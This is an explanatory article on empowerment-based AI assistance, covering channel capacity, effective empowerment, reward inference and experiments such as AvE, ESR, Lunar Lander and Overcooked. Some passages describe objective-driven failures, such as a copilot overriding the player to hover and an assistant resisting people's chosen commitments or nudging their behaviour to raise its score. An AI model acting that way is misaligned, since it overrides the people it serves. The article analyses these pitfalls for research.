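# Measuring Human Influence in Empowerment-Based Assistance: Channel Capacity or the Person's Actual Behavior

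## Helping a person without inferring their goal

An empowerment-based AI assistant acts to increase a person's influence over their surroundings, without first working out what the person wants. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later. Machine learning researchers used it mainly to give artificial agents something sensible to do when nobody had set them a task. An assistant can compute a similar measure for the person it is helping and act to increase it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported in *AvE* what was, to their knowledge, the first successful use of the idea to assist real people.

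The more established approach is to infer the person's goal from their behavior and then help with that goal. This requires a fairly detailed theory of how people act on their goals. Empowerment is appealing partly because it seems to require less theory. How much less depends on which measure of influence the designer chooses.

### A person and an assistant in one environment

Both approaches start from the same formal setting. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, a full description of the situation that covers details such as where the person stands and which doors are open. The person picks an action a_H and the assistant picks an action a_R (H for "human" and R for "robot", the usual names in this literature). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). These transition probabilities describe how the world responds, including how an action can fail.

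A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person's policy is π_H and the assistant's is π_R. A policy doesn't have to be good or deliberate, so even someone who presses buttons at random has one.

Assistance is hard because the person has a goal that the assistant cannot see. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) models a person who holds one goal *g* from a finite list of candidates and acts by a policy π_H(a | s, g), which depends on the state *s* and the goal. The assistant's policy depends only on the state.

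A small example is a wall panel with four buttons, each of which opens a different door. The person's action is a button press, and the next state is whichever door has opened. The assistant might be able to free a jammed door, rewire a button or open a door itself. It does not know which room the person wants to enter.

### Working out the goal from behavior

Reward inference treats the person's behavior as evidence about their goal. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm observes someone's actions and computes a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that those actions would serve. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an assistant should not adopt the reward function it infers as its own, since a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not end up wanting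 coffee. They proposed what researchers now call an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows that goal. The assistant therefore does well by learning about the goal and acting on what it learns.

This can work even when there are many possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goal structures. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that solving an assistance game requires a model that predicts how people respond, and that an assistant with a poor model may do badly with real people.

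The usual model is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q_g(s, a) be the value, to a person with goal *g*, of taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on from there. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability

π_H(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Better actions are likelier, but none is certain. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best one.

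Suppose that on the panel, opening the wanted door is worth 1 and opening any other is worth 0. The person then presses the correct button about 48% of the time with β = 1 and about 87% of the time with β = 3. To infer a goal, the assistant runs the formula backwards using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If all four doors start out equally likely and β = 3, one press of button 2 makes the assistant 87% confident that the person wants door 2, and three presses in a row make it 99.96% confident.

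Now suppose the person wants door 3. The labels have faded, the doors can't be seen from the panel, and the person presses button 2 three times, mistaking it for button 3. The assistant again reaches 99.96% confidence, but in the wrong door, and further presses only increase that confidence.

The formula allows for only one kind of mistake. A Boltzmann-rational person knows exactly what every action is worth but sometimes slips when choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this is not bounded rationality in the ordinary sense, because it requires a perfect estimate of the action values. Random slips are spread across the wrong buttons and average out over enough presses. But a misread label, a habit or a tendency to ignore later consequences biases the person's choices in the same direction every time, and an assistant whose model leaves out such errors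 has to interpret them as preferences. With a lower β, the assistant reaches the same wrong conclusion more slowly.

The same model is common outside robotics. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread method of training language models on people's comparisons of answers. Developers using this method typically set β to the same constant for everybody.

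A wrong model of the person can lead to serious errors in the inferred goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and had an algorithm infer their rewards. When the algorithm treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. Researchers disagree about how much error in the model is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are pessimistic, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful.

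The list of candidate goals may also omit what the person wants. Suppose the person at the panel wants two doors open at once to let air through, and the assistant's list doesn't include that goal. The assistant will still spread its confidence over the listed goals, and some of them will look likely.

### Raising the person's influence instead

Du and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a robot that operates several doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals wrongly guesses B, opens only that door, and leaves the person stuck. A robot that tries to raise the person's influence opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The robot measures influence by the number of different places the person can reach, which it can work out from the layout without guessing where the person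 wants to go.

They then compared the two kinds of assistant in a simulated grid. In the harder version, four heavy blocks hem in a simulated person at the center, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. Over 100 trials with random goals, the goal-inferring assistant's results depended heavily on its list of candidate goals. When it considered just two candidates and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and it was 50% when every square on the grid was a candidate. With the influence-raising assistant, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average.

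The failures occurred when an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal put a block on top of it. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the trial ran until it timed out. A real person would probably wave or shout, so the 50% figure reflects how this simulation works more than how often goal inference fails in practice. Goal inference was the better method when the goal list was short and correct, as Du and colleagues say.

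Du and colleagues also had a reason for their approach that would apply even if a robot could infer goals perfectly. If heavy objects block a hallway someone is trying to get down, a robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let them walk. Both get the person to the goal, but only moving the objects lets them act for themselves and leaves them free to stop halfway and turn back.

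Others doubt that people have a fixed goal to infer. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, note that people may act suboptimally, may not know their own goals, and may change their preferences. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and design a goal-agnostic assistant, meaning one that neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They cite arguments that goals shift over time and that behavior does not uniquely determine them. Their assistant still needs a model of how people would act under each possible goal.

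Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew to argue that influence can be worth having even when nobody knows what it will be used for. Most people would say they are better off owning a corkscrew, even with no wine bottle in the house and without imagining the rest of their lives with and without one. Being prepared is useful for many goals, so a measure of preparedness can stand in for goals that nobody has specified. The substitute is imperfect, because a person can gain a good deal of control over things they will never care about.

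*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the idea from grids to working software. It describes a language model trained to suggest code without inferring the programmer's intention. The model completes text while the continuation is predictable and stops where it is not. The reasoning is that boilerplate involves no real choice, and the programmer should make the choices that remain. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The sample is small, and the training method only roughly approximates any formal measure of influence, but the result is some evidence that an assistant can be useful without inferring its user's goal.

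### Influence in bits

An assistant meant to increase a person's influence needs a way to measure it. The usual measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to analyze communication. It rests on two quantities that *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains with little more than basic probability.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit: learning a fact that rules out half of the probability gives exactly 1 bit of information. An outcome with probability *p* therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones, and entropy is the average over all the outcomes:

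H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

If the four doors are equally likely to open, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify which one opens. If door 1 is certain to open, the entropy is 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between the person's action A and the next state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains, on average, once the action is known. Picture an observer who knows the person's habits but cannot see the panel, and who wants to predict which door will open. The mutual information is how much it helps the observer, on average, to be told which button the person pressed.

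When every button reliably opens its own door, knowing the button leaves no uncertainty about the door, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the door. If a person uses only buttons 1 and 2, equally often, the mutual information is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If the same person presses button 1 nine times in ten and button 2 the rest of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. An observer could already guess door 1 and be right most of the time, so learning the button usually adds little information.

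| How often the person presses buttons 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Mutual information |
| --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | about 0.47 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |

Faults in the panel also lower the mutual information. If a broken circuit makes every button open a random door, the doors still have 2 bits of entropy, but the mutual information is 0 because the button pressed has no effect on which door opens. If buttons 3 and 4 both open door 3, the mutual information is 1.5 bits for a person who presses all four buttons equally often. Opening door D gained nothing in Du and colleagues' example for the same reason.

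In every row of the table, however, the panel is identical and all four doors work; only how often the person presses each button changes. Mutual information depends on both the panel and these frequencies, so using it to measure the person's influence requires specifying the frequencies.

One option is to use whichever pressing frequencies make the number largest. This gives the channel capacity, the original meaning of empowerment, which for this panel is 2 bits for anyone who uses it. Another is to use the person's own frequencies, which gives what Myers and colleagues call effective empowerment. For the person with the 90/10 habit, it is 0.47 bits. The choice affects what an assistant will do. If the assistant connects a fifth button to a fifth door that this person will never open, the capacity rises to 2.32 bits and the effective empowerment stays the same. If it instead persuades the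 person to press buttons 1 and 2 equally often, the effective empowerment rises to 1 bit and the capacity stays the same, even though the person can't open any door they couldn't open before.

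## Channel capacity: the influence a person could have

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed to score a situation by the most information an agent could send, through its actions, into what it later senses. They borrowed the idea from the theory of communication. A channel there is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as a noisy phone line. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world itself as the channel, with actions going in and results coming out. For a person in state *s* the capacity is

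C(s) = max over p(a) of Σ_a p(a) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / p(s′)].

The double sum is the mutual information I(A; S′). Here p(a) is any probability distribution over the person's actions, and p(s′) = Σ_a p(a) P(s′ | s, a) is the resulting probability of each next state. P(s′ | s, a) includes the effect of whatever the assistant is doing, so the assistant can change the result.

The formula deliberately leaves out the person's own policy, π_H. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as an agent's potential to change the world, which they say generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. If it can reliably bring about either of two results, it has 1 bit of empowerment, even if it always brings about the same one.

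When the result of every action is certain, the capacity is log₂ of the number of different results, because the agent could make all of them equally frequent. Klyubin and colleagues' main example is an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step capacity is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some of those cells and lowers the capacity slightly. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up.

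For horizons longer than one step, the calculation treats each fixed sequence of actions as one long action and uses only the situation after the last step. The designer has to choose how many steps to look ahead and where the channel ends. Klyubin and colleagues measured results at the agent's sensors, so pushing a box that the agent couldn't perceive added nothing to its score. Du and colleagues instead define empowerment over the final state of the world.

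### Computing the maximum

Take a panel with three buttons and two doors. Button 1 always opens door 1 and button 2 always opens door 2. Button 3 opens one door or the other at random, with equal probability. Knowing that the person pressed button 1 or 2 removes all uncertainty about the door, and knowing that they pressed button 3 leaves a full bit. If the person presses button 3 a fraction *q* of the time, then H(S′ | A) = q. Two doors have at most 1 bit of entropy, so

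I(A; S′) ≤ 1 − q.

The best choice is therefore to leave button 3 alone and press the other two equally often, which gives a capacity of 1 bit. Removing button 3 would not change the capacity. A person who presses all three buttons equally often still opens each door half the time, but a third of the presses are uninformative, so the mutual information is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67 bits.

Few cases are this easy to solve by inspection. The standard method for finite lists of actions and states is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It relies on a number for each action that measures how much the action's results stand out from the overall mix:

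D(a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / p(s′)].

Mutual information is the average of D(a) over the actions, weighted by how often the person takes each one. The algorithm starts with all actions equally frequent and computes every D(a). It then multiplies each action's frequency by 2^D(a), rescales the frequencies to sum to 1, and repeats.

On the three-button panel, both doors are equally likely at the start, so D is 1 for buttons 1 and 2 and 0 for button 3. One round doubles the weight of the two reliable buttons relative to the random one. The frequencies become 40%, 40% and 20%, and the mutual information rises from 0.67 to 0.8 bits. A second round changes the frequencies to 44.4%, 44.4% and 11.1% and raises the mutual information to 0.89 bits. After ten rounds, button 3 accounts for one press in 2,049, and the mutual information is 0.9995 bits.

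At the maximum, every action in use has the same D(a), which equals the capacity, and no unused action has a higher one. If some action had a higher D(a), shifting a little frequency toward it would raise the average, so the frequencies could not have been the best ones. The three-button panel meets this condition with D equal to 1, 1 and 0. Mutual information is a concave function of the frequencies, so the algorithm cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The largest D(a) in any round is an upper limit on the capacity, so a programmer can stop once the current mutual information is close enough to it.

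The best frequencies are less obvious when a useful button is unreliable. Suppose a panel has two buttons. Button 1 always opens door 1, and button 2 opens door 2 half the time and door 1 the other half. Mutual information is highest when the person presses button 2 exactly 40% of the time. Door 2 then opens on 20% of presses, and the two values agree:

D(1) = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32

D(2) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.32

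So the capacity is about 0.32 bits, but the 60/40 split that achieves it would suit only someone trying to send messages by opening doors. A person who wants door 2 presses button 2 until it opens, and a person who wants door 1 never presses button 2.

### How an assistant uses the score

Even an agent designed to maximize its own empowerment does not act according to these frequencies. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, stress that the capacity-achieving distribution is used only to assign a value to each state. The agent then takes whichever action leads to the next state with the highest value. In their example, an agent near a cliff may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option. It won't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. If the footing is unreliable, it will stay a little back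 from the edge.

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) distinguishes the actions an agent takes from "probing" sequences, which the agent uses only in the calculation and never carries out. With an assistant, the probing sequences consist of actions the person could take. For each action the assistant might take itself, it calculates how much the person could then bring about.

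Salge and Polani suggested giving robots this objective in place of the novelist Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. A robot can follow that rule only if it understands the word "harm", whose meaning people dispute in court. The empowerment objective doesn't require a definition of harm. A dead person's capacity is zero and a trapped person's is low, so a robot that keeps the person's capacity high has a reason to prevent the person from dying or becoming trapped.

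In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot maximizing it would stand there, but only when the person is close enough to get past the barrier within the time horizon. The same calculation steers the robot away from spots right beside the person, where it would be in the way. When the robot is too far away to affect the person, small moves don't change the score, so the robot has no reason to come back. Salge and Polani therefore add the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which rewards the robot for staying within the person's influence and reacting predictably.

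They offer these measures as heuristics to run alongside a robot's main job, not as a full account of ethical behavior. The robot must recognize people and have a model of what they can perceive and do. The time horizon is another difficulty. A robot looking a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would oppose restrictions whose benefits come much later, such as environmental laws.

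However, the robot does not need a model of what the person is likely to do, with a list of candidate goals and a rationality parameter β. This is channel capacity's main advantage over reward inference.

### What the person would have to know

Channel capacity doesn't need a model of the person's behavior because it is calculated with the action frequencies that would maximize influence in the actual environment. A person could match those frequencies only by knowing what every action leads to and carrying out the chosen one without error. On the four-button panel with faded labels, capacity is 2 bits both for a person who mistakes button 2 for button 3 and for someone who knows what every button does.

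The difference is larger for a locked door. Suppose the door has a keypad, and it stays shut unless the person enters the one six-digit code that opens it. The capacity is 1 bit, because somebody could enter the right code half the time and a wrong one the other half. It is the same whether or not the person knows the code, so an assistant that maximized capacity would gain nothing by telling them. If the person enters codes at random, the mutual information is about 0.00002 bits.

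Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on an online forum for AI safety, contains a larger-scale example of this problem. It mainly argues that an advanced AI could do without a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more wealth, health and knowledge, so an AI that increased people's power would serve most of what they want in the long run. But Cannell also observes that any of us could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by sending some reasonably short string of characters over the internet. Measured by channel capacity, that money is about as available to us as the money in our bank accounts, although in practice we can't get it because nobody can work out the string.

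Cannell's suggested remedy is to count only the states a person could plausibly reach, using a realistic model of how they compute their actions. He expects capable AI systems to need such a model for their own planning anyway, so he doesn't regard the problem as important for safety. Below the essay, a reader asks what the measure gives for an agent with no clear utility function. The reply is that empowerment does not use a utility function and that one can compute it for any output channel, even one that no agent controls, though versions suitable for human-level agents would probably have to take account of "the agent's actual planning ability". This concession is substantial because a model of how well someone plans is a model of their rationality, and capacity had seemed to make such a model unnecessary.

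Another commenter imagines an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel capacity is enormous because different actions lead to different universes, but the person has no idea which action leads to which universe and can't steer toward a good one. The scenario is fanciful, but a control panel with thousands of unlabeled switches would have the same flaw on a smaller scale.

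The usual way of computing capacity can also understate what a person can do. The probing sequences are fixed scripts, which Tiomkin and colleagues call open-loop because nothing that happens along the way can alter them. Someone crossing a narrow bridge in gusty wind watches their feet and corrects after each gust. In a calculation based on fixed scripts, they would have to choose every step in advance and would fall off most of the time, so the computed capacity would be low.

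Tiomkin and colleagues therefore define process empowerment, which takes the maximum over policies that react to events instead of over fixed action sequences. It equals the open-loop version when nothing is random. It is a better measure of what is possible in a noisy world, but reaching the maximum also requires more of the person, who may have to respond correctly to every random event.

### Random actions as a shortcut

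Computing capacity exactly is too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a real person. Five possible actions over a horizon of ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences, and a continuous world has infinitely many states. Du and colleagues therefore used a shortcut in their trial with people.

Nothing is random in their grid world, so counting outcomes is enough. They sampled 1,000 possible trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. Counting doesn't work in a continuous world, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. There they simulated random actions from the current state and measured the variance of the end points. The random actions follow a third distribution, different from both the most informative one and the person's own.

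The spread of outcomes differs from mutual information because it includes variation that the person's actions don't cause, such as the random doors on the panel with the broken circuit. Du and colleagues say their substitute assumes that noise is small and about the same everywhere. A conference reviewer of their paper raised the case of an automated wheelchair at a busy street. Someone who uses the pedestrian crossing almost always reaches the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so a wheelchair that maximized the spread of outcomes might jaywalk.

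Du and colleagues compared the shortcut with the direct count and the goal-inferring assistants on the grid. Besides the trials with a person hemmed in at the center, they ran trials in which two blocks trap the person in a corner. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, then the average number of steps.

| What the assistant does | Person in a corner | Person in the center |
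| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases the count of reachable states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Increases the spread under random actions | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
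| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The step averages leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials in which goal inference worked and makes that assistant look faster than it was. Goal inference also did much better in the corner than in the center, so its failure rate depends heavily on the layout. The shortcut rarely kept the person from reaching the goal, but it added about two steps in one layout and three and a half in the other. In the trial where it failed, the assistant had put a block on the goal, the same mistake that the goal-inferring assistants made.

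The trial with people used Lunar Lander, a simple but difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's inputs. It couldn't see the flags but had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with a reward for landing at the right site and another with the same reward plus a small bonus for the spread of outcomes, which they estimated from ten random simulations at each state. They first tested both copilots with simulated players. The bonus helped most with a player who made a wrong move 30% of the time, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made no real difference with a player who tended to repeat the previous move (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it).

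Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order to cancel out the effect of practice. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one given the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for the control it left them, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. In their comments, players said the craft was steadier with this copilot, but that they had somewhat less control over the left and right thrusters.

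This is good evidence that a bonus for controllability can help real people with a hard task, but weaker evidence for assistance that ignores goals. As one reviewer pointed out, both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site and could pick up hints about its location from the player's inputs. The bonus also measured how far the lander could go, and the lander responded to the copilot as well as to the player.

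The size of the bonus was critical. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air can still go to many more places than one on the ground. Replacing the shortcut with exact capacity would not obviously help, since the thrusters give the player no influence once the round is over.

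A commenter on Cannell's essay saw the hovering lander as a sign of a general problem. People often want to make commitments that temporarily reduce their options, such as going on a deep submarine dive or being tied to a tree in a protest, and an assistant devoted to their empowerment would try to stop them. The reply was that the game is too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the mission continued for years after touchdown, hovering would end in a crash and landing would keep options open.

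That is probably right about a lander with limited fuel. But somebody then has to choose a horizon long enough to include the benefits of landing, and the commenter noted that a long horizon also causes a problem. An assistant that looks far enough ahead will always prefer that a person save their money, because spent money can no longer buy anything else.

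## Influence measured under the person's actual behavior

Channel capacity counts in full the options a person will never use or doesn't know about. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, proposes effective empowerment, which uses the person's own policy in the formula instead of the maximum. It measures how much the person's actions change what happens later, given how this person acts.

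### The definition

Suppose the person takes action a_H in state *s*. The person and the assistant then carry on as they usually do, and the world reaches some later state s⁺. The influence of the action is

I(a_H; s⁺ | s) = E[ log P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s) ].

This is mutual information again, written as a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the later state given the person's action. The denominator is the probability an observer would give that later state knowing the current state and the person's habits, but not the action. The average covers the person's actions, weighted by how often they take each one, and the states that follow.

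The calculation looks ahead by a random number of steps. After each step it stops with probability 1 − γ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so γ = 0.9 gives a look-ahead of about ten steps on average. Effective empowerment is the discounted sum of these influences over the whole interaction:

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t I(a_H,t; s⁺ | s_t) ].

Because the score is a sum, an assistant can have a reason to accept a low value now for a higher one later, for instance by clearing a path that the person won't reach for several steps.

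Over several steps, capacity takes the person's whole sequence of actions as the input, while effective empowerment takes only the current action and counts whatever the person does afterward as part of how the world responds. Suppose someone walks around a table to reach a chair, going left half the time and right the other half. Their choice of direction gives one bit of information about where they are one step later, but none about where they are once they have sat down. Capacity would still count every other place they could have walked to.

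Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, trace the distinction between capacity and effective empowerment to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called the realized quantity "actualized" empowerment. They compare capacity to standing on a mountain peak with many trails leading down, and effective empowerment to walking down one of them. Their version measures the influence of a randomly chosen skill, meaning a whole learned way of behaving, instead of a single action. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower bound on capacity. The bound holds for any given channel because capacity is the maximum influence over all action frequencies, including the person's actual ones.

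### Why use actual behavior

Myers and colleagues give a practical reason for the change. An assistant collects samples of what the person it works with does, but capacity depends on what a more capable person would have done in the same situation, and the assistant has no samples of that. The same constraint applies to recorded data. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), three of the four comparison methods estimate mutual information under the behavior that produced the recordings.

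Their other reason is that an assistant should help people reach the states those people want to reach, not every possible state, and they take a person's current behavior as the guide to which states those are. The measure is also well defined for any policy, so the assistant doesn't have to assume that the person is pursuing a reward.

The locked door with a six-digit code shows the advantage of measuring influence under the person's actual behavior. Sharing the code doesn't change the capacity, but it can change the effective empowerment. For someone who enters codes at random, effective empowerment is almost 0. If the assistant tells them the code, it rises to 1 bit if they then open the door on half of their visits, but falls to 0 if they open it on every visit.

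### Learning the score from experience

Estimating the two probabilities directly is difficult when a state is something like an image of a kitchen. Myers and colleagues' algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates their ratio by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell which later state really followed a given situation and which ones came from elsewhere in the data. The algorithm repeats five steps:

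1. The person and the assistant act together, and the algorithm stores the states and both agents' actions.
2. It draws a batch of situations, each consisting of a state and both agents' actions, and pairs each one with a state *g* from later in the same episode. One network turns the situation into a list of numbers φ(s, a_R, a_H), and another turns the later state into a list ψ(g). Training makes the inner product of the two lists large for true pairs and small for mismatched ones. Once training has converged, the inner product equals log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g)] up to a constant.
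3. A third network, φ′(s, a_R), goes through the same training without seeing the person's action. Its inner product with ψ(g) approaches log [P(g | s, a_R) / P(g)], again up to a constant.
4. The algorithm subtracts the second estimate from the first. P(g) cancels, which leaves log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)] plus a constant that makes no difference to which assistant policy is best.
5. A standard reinforcement learning method treats this difference as the assistant's reward and adjusts the assistant's policy to collect more of it over time.

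In the earlier example, the person presses button 1 nine times in ten and button 2 the rest of the time. When they press button 1 and door 1 opens, the reward is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. When they press button 2 and door 2 opens, it is 3.32 bits. The average is 0.47 bits, as calculated above. The assistant therefore gets its largest single rewards when the person does something unusual that has a visible effect.

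Planning ahead was essential. A greedy version that maximized only the immediate reward did much worse than the version with γ = 0.9. Hiding the assistant's own action from the networks also hurt performance, mostly on difficult grids.

### Tests with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' grid of movable blocks, including harder versions with more blocks. With two blocks, ESR and Du and colleagues' method (AvE) reached similar results, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did significantly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two assistants that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on every version except the one with two blocks.

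The larger test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
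| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. In one episode, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to it, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the person's lead, since the second onion made the person's action have a greater effect.

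The other trained assistants were weak baselines. Neither clearly beat random actions in any kitchen, and both did far worse in Cramped Room. The results also don't settle whether effective empowerment is a better objective than capacity, because no experiment compared ESR with an accurate estimate of capacity. AvE relies on the random-action shortcut, and it may have failed because random actions probably rarely get a dish cooked.

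No real people took part in the experiments, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. ESR needs to observe the person's actions directly, and it learns by trial and error while working alongside them. The assistant can make any number of bad attempts with a simulated cook, but a real cook might lose patience or change how they cook, and the assistant would then be measuring different behavior.

### A decisive person scores zero

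On the four-button panel, someone who always presses button 2 has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, because anyone who knows their habits can predict which door will open. Someone who presses buttons at random has 2 bits. If both want door 2, the first person gets it every time despite the lower score, while the second gets it one time in four.

The reason is easier to see if the formula runs in the other direction. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

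I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′),

the uncertainty about the person's action before seeing the result, minus the uncertainty afterward. Belikov uses this form to build an estimator. A model looks at the situation before and after and guesses what the agent did, and the score is how much better it guesses than someone who knows only the agent's habits. When the habits already predict the action perfectly, there is nothing left to improve. Influence measured this way can never exceed the unpredictability of the person's actions.

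Suppose a broken circuit makes every button open a random door. Repairing it raises the capacity from 0 to 2 bits. For the person who always presses button 2, it raises the chance of getting the right door from 25% to 100%. Their effective empowerment is 0 before and after the repair, so an assistant that maximized it for this person alone would have no reason to fix the circuit. Once the panel works, the assistant could raise their effective empowerment only by getting them to vary their presses.

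Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's goal and the states they observe fully determine their actions, those actions generate no information once the goal is known. They describe maximizing this kind of information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities, because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

### Averaging over possible goals

The zero disappears if the calculation covers more than one goal. Suppose a person wants one of four doors each day, each equally likely, and always presses the right button. If the state doesn't record the day's goal, an observer sees each button pressed a quarter of the time. Repairing the broken circuit then raises the averaged score from 0 to 2 bits, so the assistant has a good reason to do it. ESR would estimate this averaged score from data that mixed the days together, without anyone having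 to list the goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what the averaged score contains. For a single press and a goal G, it splits exactly into two parts:

I(A; S′) = I(G; S′) + I(A; S′ | G).

The term I(G; S′), which they call goal revelation, measures how much an observer can learn from the result about the person's goal. The term I(A; S′ | G) measures the influence that the goal doesn't explain, as when a slip or an experiment affects which door opens. For longer interactions, they use directed information, a version of mutual information that counts how actions affect later states but not how states affect later actions.

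The split can be calculated for Boltzmann-rational users of the panel, who value the right door at 1 and the others at 0. All figures are in bits.

| How the person presses buttons | Score for one known goal | Score averaged over four goals | Part that reveals the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the right one | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right 87% of the time (β = 3) | 0.76 | 2 | 1.24 |
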